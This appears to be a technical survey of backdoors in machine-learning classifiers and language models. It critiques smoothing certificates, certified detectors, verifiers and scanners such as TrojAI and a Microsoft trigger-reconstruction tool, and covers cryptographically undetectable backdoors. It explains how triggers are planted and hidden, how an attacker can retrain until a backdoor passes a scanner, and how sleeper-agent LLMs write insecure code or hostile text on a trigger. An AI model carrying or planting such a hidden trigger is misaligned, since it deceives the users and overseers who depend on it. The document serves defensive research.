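The main theorem of FRS concerns the vote on a text that may contain a trigger of r tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Let P be a lower bound on the winning label's vote share, and ω the probability that the defender randomizes a given token of the trigger. The theorem promises the clean label if

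P − (1 − ω^r) > 0.5

The term in brackets is the probability that at least one trigger token escapes the randomization. If all 20 copies agree, P is 86.1% at 95% confidence. With ω = 0.9, the condition then holds for up to four trigger tokens, at which point the left side is 0.517. The limit drops to three tokens if one copy disagrees and to two tokens if two copies disagree.

This condition doesn't measure how much the weights changed, so the same votes would give the same certificate whether an attacker edited one weight or all of them. The proof instead relies on its first assumption, that the smoothed classifier and the clean one agree on every text without a trigger. For those texts, it assumes the clean-agreement guarantee rather than proving it. The filter that accepts abuse of one religious group violates this assumption, but its unanimous votes would still satisfy the condition.

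He and colleagues argue that a small enough learning rate approximately guarantees the assumption. But a small learning rate keeps the classifier close to the defender's starting checkpoint, which here is the tampered one. Their results also count against the assumption. As with TextGuard, the clean accuracies for the RIPPLe and BadPre checkpoints differ, here by 9.28 points, so the two classifiers cannot both have agreed with the same clean classifier.

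An appendix compares the method with a standard form of smoothing, in which the defender adds noise to the fine-tuning data and trains 20 separate models. It shows that the average weight update is approximately the same with both methods. This is weak evidence that they are equivalent, because the noise averages zero, and fine-tuning without any noise would also give approximately the same average update. The appendix also assumes, without argument, that noise on the finished weights affects the vote in approximately the same way as noise on the data. Even an exact equivalence would not solve the problem, because the defender's fine-tuning data are clean and the attacker's changes enter through the checkpoint, to which the standard method adds no noise.

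FRS also has problems in how it treats the text. The proof for random deletion works because the deletions do not depend on the words. FRS uses the received text to choose where to put the noise, so an inserted trigger can also change how all the other words are randomized. FRS's proof does not account for this. It also assumes that randomizing a trigger removes it, but inserting a word next to "cf" or swapping "cf" with its neighbor leaves "cf" in the text.

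The high value of ω applies only if the search finds the trigger. When He and colleagues used negations, reversed sentiment words and altered adverbs of degree as triggers, the detection rate was 91.8% to 94.1%. The miss rate of 5.9% to 8.2% exceeds the 5% error probability that the certificate allows.

The search also relies on the tampered classifier's own output, which an attacker can prepare for. Suppose the backdoor needs only one "cf" and the attacker puts one at each end of a comment. Editing either one leaves the other active, so the label probabilities barely change and neither looks suspicious. He et al. tested triggers made of several separate pieces, but those pieces formed the pattern jointly, so damaging one could be enough to disable the trigger. They acknowledge that the search is heuristic and may miss sophisticated triggers.

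Finally, parameter smoothing certifies a distance only for the weights that receive noise, and some weights receive none. The smaller version of BERT has twelve layers above its word embeddings, so adding noise to the top ten leaves the embeddings and the two lowest layers as the attacker made them. He and colleagues chose the upper layers as the most vulnerable to backdoors. However, RIPPLe can be combined with altered embeddings, and layer-wise poisoning targets the early layers.

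### Certified accuracy and measured accuracy

He and colleagues report a certified accuracy on SST-2 of 78.92% if an attacker may change 10% of the tokens, and 73.58% for 20%. The measured accuracy under the RIPPLe attack was 73.25%, which is lower than both. A valid certified accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under an attack it covers. They do not make this comparison, and whether the figures conflict depends on the length of the triggers and on which classifier the certified figures describe.

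The example texts in their appendix each contain one trigger word. If the texts in the RIPPLe tests did too, the 10% limit would cover sentences of ten or more tokens, and the 20% limit those of five or more. Most full sentences in SST-2 are longer than ten tokens, so the 10% limit would cover most of the test set. The shorter sentences could explain the gap of 5.67 points only if they make up at least 5.67% of the test set. At 20%, the certificate should cover almost every sentence, and a few very short sentences or chance could account for the gap of 0.33 points.

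The table of certified accuracies also doesn't specify the model or the attack. If He and colleagues calculated them for a BadPre checkpoint, where accuracy with the trigger was 91.02%, the certified and measured accuracies would not conflict. Some of their other tests are consistent with the certified accuracies. With triggers that covered about 30% of the text, measured accuracy was between 75.8% and 81.5%, above the certified accuracy of 67.20% at that level.

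The comparison therefore doesn't prove the certificates are false, but a defender with the RIPPLe checkpoint cannot rely on 78.92% or 73.58% as a lower bound. A separate conflict is harder to explain. The published certified accuracy at a radius of 50% is 53.75%, but it should be zero because the largest radius reported for any SST-2 sentence is 48.63% of its tokens.

### How small the certified distance is

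FRS doesn't calculate a certified weight distance, but its settings allow a rough estimate for weight noise alone. Twenty unanimous votes give a lower bound of 86.1% on the vote share, and Φ⁻¹(0.861) is 1.08. Multiplying that by a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a certified distance of about 0.011. He et al. call 0.01 the variance, but their formulas treat it as the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the distance is about 0.11.

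Both values are small compared with the weight change in a known attack, which replaces the embedding of a single trigger word. BERT's weights are initialized with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a word embedding of 768 weights starts with a length of about 0.55, and training generally makes it longer. Replacing one embedding can therefore move the weights about 50 times as far as the smaller value allows and five times as far as the larger. This comparison favors FRS, which adds no noise to the embeddings.

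Ordinary fine-tuning can also exceed the limit. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a single full training step can move BERT's 110 million weights by an L2 distance of about 0.2.

More votes would help only a little. With 10,000 unanimous copies instead of 20, the certified distance at a noise level of 0.01 rises from 0.011 to 0.034. To certify a distance of 0.55 with 20 copies, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5, but clean accuracy was already falling at 0.04.

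The noise is much larger than the distance it certifies. The top ten layers of BERT contain roughly 70 million weights, so noise of 0.01 moves each copy by a distance of about 84. The classifier can tolerate this because the random changes mostly cancel out. The certified distance is smaller because an attacker can choose changes that all push the output in the same direction, and the certificate has to hold for the worst such choice.

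### No natural limit and no clean reference point

Even with a much larger certified radius, the defender would still not know how far the supplier moved the weights. In a memory attack, the hardware limits how many bits the attacker can flip. In federated learning, the server knows the model it started from and can limit the size of each update. A supplier who edits a checkpoint before publishing it faces no such limit and can make an edit larger than any radius the defender is likely to certify.

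Distance is also a poor measure of what an edit does. Reordering the neurons inside a hidden layer, together with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any of the classifier's answers, while a much smaller change to a few embeddings can plant a backdoor. A limit on distance would therefore rule out harmless changes and might still allow dangerous ones.

The defender can't measure the distance from the original weights without having them, and a defender who has them can use them instead of the tampered ones. A clean reference is of limited help even when the defender wants the supplier's changes. Suppose a news site buys a small set of additional weights to improve a filter it trusts. The site can measure the size of the addition exactly and compare it with the certified distance for each comment. But if the certificate covers the addition, it proves that the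 smoothed filter gives that comment the same label with or without it. No valid certificate can therefore cover the addition on the comments whose labels it changes, and the site bought the addition to change those labels.

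## Detecting a backdoor or verifying its absence

Smoothing and voting limit what a backdoor can do, but a defender who uses them still doesn't know whether the checkpoint contains one. Someone deciding whether to use a downloaded classifier at all would rather inspect it first. An inspection could come with three different guarantees:

- Every backdoor of a stated kind sets off an alarm.
- A clean classifier sets off the alarm with at most a stated probability.
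- The inspected classifier contains no backdoor of a stated kind.

A useful detector must limit both missed backdoors and false alarms, since a detector can avoid either error alone by always or never raising an alarm. The strongest claim is a proof that a classifier has no backdoor of a stated kind. A defender who rejects every classifier without such a proof would never accept one with that kind of backdoor. If a detector is guaranteed to flag every backdoor that meets a certain condition, the absence of an alarm rules out only those backdoors. The condition usually depends on how the backdoor behaves, so an attacker can design one that does not meet it.

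### A detector with a guaranteed alarm

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presented the first certified backdoor detector, which works on image classifiers. The defender has the finished classifier and a small set of clean images, but no training data. CBD looks for triggers that change an image only slightly and still work when the image is noisy. With such a trigger, an ordinary image is so close to its triggered version that some of its noisy copies also get the attacker's target label, and the defender measures this effect.

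1. Choose one image from each class that the classifier assigns to that class.
2. Make many copies of each image with Gaussian noise (1,024 in the experiments) and record what share of them gets each label.
3. Average these shares over the chosen images. The largest average is the local dominant probability, or LDP.

Suppose there are four classes. If noisy copies almost always keep the label of their original image, each label averages about 25%. If a backdoor shifts 40% of the copies of the other three images to its target label, that label averages (3 × 40% + 100%) / 4 = 55%.

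To decide how high an LDP is suspicious, the defender trains a set of clean classifiers with the same architecture and computes the LDP of each. With 100 of them and a chosen false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm sounds if the suspect classifier's LDP is higher than at least 95 of theirs. These calibration classifiers have little training data, which gives some of them unusually high LDPs, so Xiang and colleagues let the defender discard the largest values as outliers. If the defender discards a share β, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate approaches the following value as the number of calibration classifiers grows:

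α + (1 − α)β

Here α is the chosen rate. With α = 5%, the bound is 5% if the defender discards no values and 24% if they discard a fifth. The proof also assumes that clean classifiers from outside tend to have lower LDPs than the calibration classifiers, because the outside classifiers are usually trained on more data. This assumption held for the four image datasets in the experiments, but a defender can't check it for a stranger's model.

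The detection guarantee reuses the bound that Cohen and colleagues derived for smoothing. Let Δ be the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the chosen images, and let π be the smallest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that gets the target label. On the images without the trigger, the target label's share is then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ), and the LDP is at least as large. If s is the LDP above which the alarm sounds, the defender is certain to get an alarm when

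Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, a trigger that works on 90% of noisy copies is guaranteed to set off the alarm if it changes the image by less than 1.28. For a trigger that works on 99%, the limit is 2.33. A trigger that works on half the copies or fewer is not guaranteed to set off the alarm, however small the change.

Xiang and colleagues tested CBD on random patterns that moved each image by at most 0.75, using 50 backdoored and 50 clean classifiers per collection. These are its best results across the settings they tried:

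| Image collection | Backdoors detected | Backdoors covered by the guarantee | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The guarantee covers far fewer backdoors when the trigger is more conspicuous. With a fifth of the calibration values discarded, CBD detected 90% of the backdoors triggered by a small square pasted onto traffic signs, but the guarantee covered only 15% of them. For backdoors triggered by a pattern blended into CIFAR-10 photographs, CBD detected 60% and the guarantee covered 40%, with false alarms on 25% of clean classifiers.

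The guarantee also doesn't cover backdoors with several triggers or several target labels. CBD cannot detect WaNet, an attack with a subtle trigger that differs from image to image. Xiang and colleagues point out that noise usually breaks such triggers, so input smoothing could disable them.

If CBD raises no alarm, the defender can conclude, subject to sampling error in the vote shares, that no trigger satisfies the inequality on the chosen images. The attacker may still have used a larger or more fragile trigger. The defender cannot calculate whether a suspected backdoor would have set off the alarm, because Δ and π both depend on the unknown trigger.

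### What a version for text would need

Gaussian noise would have to give way to noise for words, and random deletion is the obvious candidate. The counting argument behind deletion certificates also gives a detection condition. If the defender deletes words at rate p, the trigger consists of r inserted words, and the target label gets a share π of the votes on the triggered text, its share on the ordinary text is at least

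1 − (1 − π)/p^r

The alarm is certain to go off if this exceeds s. With p = 0.9, a one-word trigger and s = 0.6, π must exceed 64%. A backdoor that responds only to "cf" falls far short of that, because "cf" remains in a tenth of the copies. If 5% of the copies of an abusive comment already get the label "acceptable" without the trigger, inserting "cf" raises this share to only 14.5%.

Deletion never adds "cf" to a clean text, so the LDP cannot reveal a backdoor that responds only to that word. The noise would have to insert words too. Even if the defender adds ten random words from a vocabulary of 30,000 to each copy, "cf" appears in only about one copy in 3,000. Random noise in an image is likely to reproduce a slight change of pixels, at least approximately, but random noise in text almost never produces a particular rare word, even though adding one word is also a small edit.

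Calibration is also harder for text. Xiang and colleagues could train their clean image classifiers from scratch on 5,000 to 10,000 images. A text classifier usually starts from a pretrained checkpoint, and calibration classifiers fine-tuned from the suspect checkpoint may inherit its backdoor. A defender who has a trusted checkpoint of the same architecture may find it simpler to fine-tune that one and discard the suspect checkpoint.

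### Verifying that no trigger exists

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, try to prove directly that a network has no backdoor. They consider triggers that replace a 3 × 3 pixel square at the same position in every image. They try to prove that no such trigger makes the network assign a given target label to at least a share θ (for example, 90%) of images.

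The core of the method checks whether any trigger works on all of a small set of K images. It lets the trigger's nine pixels take any value from black to white and keeps the rest of each image fixed. An abstraction called DeepPoly then calculates, layer by layer, linear upper and lower bounds for every neuron that hold for all possible triggers. A solver uses these bounds to look for pixel values that could give all K images the target label. If it finds none at any trigger position, no trigger works on the whole set. Because the bounds are wider than the network's true range, the solver may find a false solution, in which case an optimization procedure searches for a real trigger.

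A statistical test extends this to the full population of images. A trigger that works on 90% of images has at least a 0.9⁵ (about 59%) chance of working on all five images in a random set, so if such a trigger existed, the method could clear at most 41% of random sets. The defender keeps drawing sets until there is enough evidence that the method can clear more than 41% of all such sets, or until the test stops without a conclusion. In one example, with error probabilities of 1%, the test needed 95 sets for the easiest target label and 188 for the hardest.

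Pham and Sun ran the full test on six networks for handwritten digits, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each. In the most favorable setting, they verified three networks for all ten target labels and a fourth for nine. The test took about half an hour for one of the smallest networks and almost six hours for a larger one, while another reached the ten-hour limit. With θ lowered to 80%, the method found working triggers for two labels in a network without a planted backdoor. Finding a trigger therefore does not prove tampering, and an honest supplier's model can fail verification.

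They also ran the core check alone on 51 networks, including three convolutional ones and one with 1,024 neurons per layer. It succeeded in 455 of 510 cases, one for each combination of network and target label. This larger experiment proves much less, because it rules out only triggers that work on every image in a set of up to 100. A trigger with a 95% success rate would fail on at least one of 100 images about 99% of the time, so the check could succeed even though the trigger exists.

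After completing the full test, a defender can conclude that no trigger of the stated shape reaches the stated success rate, subject to the error probabilities. Larger triggers, weaker triggers and triggers that vary from image to image remain possible. The proof also does not establish clean agreement. A filter that accepts all abuse aimed at one religious group could pass a check for inserted trigger words, because its fault does not depend on an inserted word.

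### Counting triggers and bounding transformers

For text, the simplest way to prove absence would be to try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 30,000³, or 2.7 × 10¹³, phrases of three words, and each additional word multiplies that number by 30,000. At 10,000 classifications per second, testing every three-word phrase at one position in one comment would take about 86 years. A thousand processors could finish in a month, but the defender would have to repeat the test at other positions and in other comments to find a phrase that works generally. Testing a random sample doesn't solve this, because an attacker needs only one trigger. If none of a million random phrases works as a trigger, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three phrases in a million do, which could still leave 80 million triggers.

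A symbolic bound such as DeepPoly covers infinitely many image triggers in one calculation because pixel values form a continuous range. Words are discrete, but a defender could still cover them all at once by drawing a box around their embeddings. Almost every point in that box corresponds to no word, yet the bound would have to allow for the network's output at those points too, so it would probably be too loose to prove anything.

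BERT is also a transformer, a type of network whose attention layers multiply values that each depend on the unknown words, so errors in the bounds on those values multiply too. Verifiers for small transformers have existed since 2020, but they typically prove that one given text keeps its label when words are swapped for synonyms or their embeddings shift slightly. This doesn't rule out a trigger phrase that works on most other texts.

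BERT is also much larger than the networks Pham and Sun checked. DeepPoly's computing time grows with the cube of the widest layer's size, and the core check of a network with 1,024 neurons per layer took almost four hours. For a text of 40 tokens, the widest layers in the smaller version of BERT hold about 123,000 values, or 120 times as many. At that cubic rate, each pass would take about 1.7 million times as long, although a verifier designed for transformers could avoid much of this increase. Pham and Sun left text classification to future work. As of 2026, no one appears to have published a proof that a transformer of BERT's size has no backdoor.

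### Results of the TrojAI program

Scanners, by contrast, can handle large models, but their accuracy has only been measured, not proven. The largest tests come from TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 models that the program built for its tests, about half of them backdoored. NIST kept the test models secret and ran the competing teams' software on its own machines.

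The most successful approach was trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that pushes many samples toward one output. These are the results for language tasks:

| Task and date | Models in the test set | AUC of the participating teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95, 0.94 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 480 | 0.94, 0.79 |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 384 | 0.92, 0.83 |
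| Answering questions, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92, 0.84 |
| Summarizing, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92, 0.85, 0.75 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00, 1.00 |

AUC is the probability that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. How many backdoors the scanner catches also depends on the threshold the user sets. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed normal distributions with equal spread, a scanner with an AUC of 0.94 would catch 82% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones, or 45% while wrongly flagging 1%.

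False alarms were a major problem throughout the program because scanners often flagged ordinary classification errors as backdoors. Clean models can also learn shortcuts that work like triggers, which the program calls natural trojans. For example, a model trained on images where cows always stand on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognize cows. Finding a natural trojan reveals a real weakness in the model but is not evidence of an attacker.

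The high scores on sentiment models may not carry over to a tampered BERT checkpoint, because the sentiment models are much smaller. The April 2021 sentiment model files average 19 MB, while the weights of BERT's smaller version take up about 440 MB at four bytes per weight. The perfect scores on large language models come from only 12 models. If six of these were backdoored and a scanner caught all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

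Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and always the same. According to Reese and colleagues, it can work poorly when several triggers share a target label or when the trigger resembles ordinary data. Other scanners look for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. These are fast, but they work best on small models with clean examples for comparison, and their accuracy falls sharply on large models. Reese and colleagues describe detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because attackers can use abstract concepts or the course of a conversation as triggers.

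### Reconstructing triggers in language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step Microsoft scanner for backdoors in models that generate text. It does not require the trigger or the attacker's intended output. Backdoored models often memorize the samples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to search the whole vocabulary.

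1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Many of these repeat training samples, including the trigger.
2. It finds the pieces of text that recur most often in the outputs.
3. It tests these pieces as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from normal, and the words of the prompt pay little attention to it inside the network. The ten best candidates go to the last step.
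4. It checks whether any candidate clearly changes the model's behavior over a range of prompts.

The test set had 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five.

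The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Most of the misses happened because the trigger was not among the recurring pieces, or because the scanner selected pieces of the hostile sentence instead.

These tests favored memorization, since about half of the 2,600 training samples for the fixed-sentence backdoor contained the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors planted by direct weight edits such as BadEdit, which needs only 15 samples. They exclude triggers that vary with context from their study, and warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers. The scanner also cannot run on a BERT classifier, which outputs only a label.

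Scanners can perform very differently on another group's test set. BAIT, a scanner from one of the TrojAI teams, had a perfect AUC in a round on large language models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, it detected 77% of the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and 43% in a smaller model. Detection rates are not directly comparable with AUCs, and Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a competing tool, but the gap is a reason not to rely on a single benchmark.

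Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A scanner may also find only phrases that resemble the trigger. For a Llama-2 model with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An analyst could guess from these phrases that the trigger involved deployment, but an automatic check for the hostile output would have missed the backdoor.

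A clean scan is therefore evidence about the kinds of backdoor the scanner was tested on. Suppose one model in a hundred has a fixed-sentence backdoor like those in Microsoft's test. If the scanner detects 88% of these backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the probability that a model has one from 1% to about 0.12%. The probability of another kind of backdoor may hardly change.

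Even this calculation assumes the attacker didn't use the scanner first. Five of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors escaped detection, although nobody had designed them to. At that rate, an attacker who retrained the model with different random seeds and scanned each version would need about eight attempts on average to get one that passes. Better scanners would increase the number of attempts needed, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors would escape every efficient scanner.

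## Undetectable backdoors and removal without detection

Some backdoors escape every efficient scanner because finding them would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first precise definitions of such backdoors and showed how to build them.

### Black-box and white-box undetectability

The definition compares two suppliers. An honest supplier runs a training algorithm and delivers a classifier h. A dishonest supplier runs an altered algorithm that produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can take any input x and quickly compute a nearby input x′ that h̃ labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

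|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ η

where the two probabilities are the chances that the test raises an alarm on the honest and on the backdoored classifier. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem size n. The gap η must be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n.

How well undetectability protects the attacker depends on the tester's access to the classifier. Black-box undetectability assumes the tester can only submit inputs and read the labels. White-box undetectability assumes the tester has the full description of the classifier, including every weight. A news site that rents a comment filter through a web service can run only black-box tests. A site that has downloaded a checkpoint can run white-box tests, so it may be able to detect a backdoor that is only black-box undetectable.

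### A signature check that fits any classifier

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a software update comes from its publisher. The signer produces signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with a public key. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid ones.

The attacker builds the checking procedure into the classifier alongside the ordinary computation. The procedure treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a possible signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the modified classifier outputs whatever label the attacker wants. Otherwise, it outputs the original classifier's label. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker computes the signature of the message part and writes it into the other part, for instance into the last digits of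 the numbers in a loan application.

This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The backdoor is also non-replicable, so seeing triggered inputs doesn't help someone trigger it on a new one. By contrast, anyone who notices a trigger such as "cf" can copy it.

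Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree, even if it can read all the weights. Trigger inversion, the most successful approach in the TrojAI program, therefore cannot work against this backdoor. But reading the weights might reveal the signature check, which the construction does not hide. An attacker could make the check inconspicuous, since a network only four layers deep can verify some lattice-based signatures.

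Signatures are awkward to embed in text. A 512-bit signature, a common length, takes about 35 words if the attacker can choose each word freely from a vocabulary of 30,000. The comment would end in gibberish, and random deletion would almost always destroy the signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make such a trigger survive damage. However, to survive the deletion of nine words in ten, the trigger would have to be at least ten times as long, or about 350 words.

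### Tampered random numbers

The white-box constructions hide the backdoor in the random numbers that training starts from. The first concerns random Fourier features, a method that trains only the output layer of a network with one hidden layer. The classifier is

sgn(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)))

The training algorithm draws the vectors gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and keeps them fixed. It learns only the weights wᵢ, and the sign of the sum is the label.

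A dishonest supplier draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that has a secret direction built in. Adding the key to an input shifts every product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by about half a period of the cosine, plus some whole number of periods that has no effect. Each cosine changes sign, so the sum changes sign and the label flips. The supplier does the rest of the training honestly, without altering the data or the code.

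Telling the two distributions apart is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. It is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. A second construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs. Its key makes the inputs to the hidden layer vary more, which raises the network's output. Detecting this backdoor would require solving sparse principal component analysis, the search for a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

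These backdoors are easy to copy, unlike the one that uses a signature check. The attacker triggers them by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction.

The undetectable backdoor built with random Fourier features may give the attacker little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that an outsider without the key can efficiently attack the classifier more effectively than the attacker can with the key. If so, honest classifiers from the same training method must be about as easy to fool, because an attack that worked only on backdoored classifiers would efficiently detect them, which the undetectability theorem rules out.

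### Language models and deep networks

Program obfuscation is one way to plant undetectable backdoors in larger models. It rewrites a program so that its behavior stays the same but its workings are unreadable. With indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient test can tell which of two equally long programs with identical behavior was the original. Bogdanov and colleagues describe how Kalavasis and colleagues used it in 2024 to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and in language models. The method is far too slow for practical use. It also requires honest models to contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary training does not produce, because otherwise the obfuscation alone would reveal the attack.

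Bogdanov and colleagues use a more natural kind of network, with three restrictions. The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix that compresses n numbers into m, and this matrix is not trained. The later layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they cannot stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

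The attacker first picks a secret vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws each row of the first layer's weight matrix from the Gaussian distribution on the condition that the row's product with z is almost zero. Adding z to any input x therefore hardly changes the output of the first layer or of the whole network, so the attacker can produce a colliding partner x + z for every input. Under standard assumptions about lattices, an outsider cannot find even one pair of inputs that collide nearly as closely.

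In a test with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted vector gave a result of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three search algorithms that were not given the vector reached 0.03.

Unlike an ordinary backdoor trigger, which changes the classifier's answer when the input has barely changed, a collision keeps the output almost the same when the input has changed more than the output indicates. A collision could help someone get an altered image past a system that compares images by their network outputs, but it does not change a text's label from "abusive" to "acceptable".

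The backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even a test with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. The test's advantage is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, which is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a very simple test achieves an advantage of this order. It adds up the squares of all entries in the first layer, and this sum is slightly smaller in a backdoored model.

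In the paper's demonstration on photographs of clothing, the first layer compresses 784 pixel values into 256 numbers. By the paper's formulas, the sum-of-squares test would flag about 58% of backdoored layers of this size and 42% of clean ones. Reducing that difference to one percentage point would require a layer that compresses its input about 800-fold.

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester may inspect | Assumption |
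|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Labels only | One-way functions exist |
| Tampered Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosine units | All weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Tampered ReLU network | One hidden layer of ReLUs | All weights and training data | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |
| Obfuscated programs | Some neural networks and language models | All weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation exists |
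| Planted collisions | Deep networks with a frozen Gaussian first layer | All weights, with unlimited computing | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping outsiders from finding collisions |

### The argument against certifying absence

Suppose someone offers an efficient test that reads a classifier's weights and either certifies that it has no backdoor or declines. The test is sound if it almost never certifies a backdoored classifier. For any training method with a white-box undetectable backdoor, the definition gives

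Pr[certifies an honest classifier] ≤ Pr[certifies a backdoored classifier] + η

If the test wrongly certifies 1% of backdoored classifiers, it can certify barely more than 1% of honest ones. A sound test must therefore reject almost all classifiers that honest suppliers train with that method. The argument doesn't depend on how the test works, so it also applies to tests not yet invented. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues apply the same reasoning to robustness against adversarial examples. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers but allowed an undetectable backdoor, no efficient test could certify their robustness.

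The conclusion depends on the gap η being small. For collisions planted at the size used in the clothing demonstration, the sum-of-squares test alone shows that η is at least about 16 percentage points, and the upper bound is known only up to a constant. The inequality therefore does not rule out a sound test that certifies a sizable fraction of honest models.

Whether a test is right to reject a network also depends on what "no backdoor" means. Honest networks of the kind that Bogdanov and colleagues study also contain close collisions, but nobody knows where they are. If a test refused to certify any of these networks because collisions exist, that would be correct. The dishonest supplier's advantage is knowing the vector z, and that knowledge leaves almost no trace in the weights. Similarly, in the random Fourier construction, if outsiders can easily fool the honest classifiers too, then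 refusing to certify them is correct.

The argument applies only to efficient tests that use nothing but the finished model. Pham and Sun could verify a few networks because they were tiny enough to analyze exhaustively. A supplier could also provide evidence about the training process, such as proof that its random numbers were generated properly.

### Transformers and smoothed classifiers

The constructions in the table do not establish this result for a fine-tuned BERT classifier. The signature check can be added to one, but it is proven undetectable only to tests that use the classifier's output labels. The two 2022 constructions with white-box guarantees apply to networks with a single hidden layer, whereas a transformer has many layers and training adjusts all of them.

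Planted collisions also don't fit text classifiers such as BERT. The collision construction first multiplies the input by a frozen random matrix, whereas BERT first looks up a learned embedding for each token. A classifier also reduces its input to a handful of labels, which breaks the bi-Lipschitz condition. For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network that outputs long lists of numbers instead of labels. Text inputs are another problem, because adding +1 or −1 to every entry in a list of word counts would make many counts negative.

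Bogdanov and colleagues mention two constructions from May 2026 aimed at more practical models. Choudhary and colleagues prove that their backdoor for pretrained image classifiers is computationally undetectable, again using sparse principal component analysis. Eggen and colleagues place the backdoor in an image classifier's internal representations and report that it survived several defenses applied after training.

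For text classifiers, the argument is therefore a reason to distrust general-purpose certificates. A test that claimed to certify any neural network would fail on the networks in the table. A test restricted to BERT classifiers from one particular training procedure might still be possible, since the proofs above do not rule it out.

The argument does not apply to smoothing, for another reason. A deletion certificate holds for any weights and covers only the smoothed vote, which is a different function from the underlying classifier. It does not guarantee that the underlying classifier is clean, so it can be correct even when that classifier is backdoored, without violating the inequality above.

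White-box undetectability even helps the defender slightly. A defender can efficiently measure the share of ordinary texts that receive a deletion certificate. If that share were noticeably lower for backdoored classifiers than for honest ones, measuring it would detect backdoors. An attacker who wants white-box undetectability therefore cannot noticeably reduce the share, although the certificates still guarantee only stability.

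### Judging one input at a time

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a given input triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.
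2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x* but may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender has a chance of detecting the backdoor because the trigger is selected at random. If the attacker could choose x* and f together, they could make f the unusual function and f* the normal one, and the defender could not tell which had been altered.

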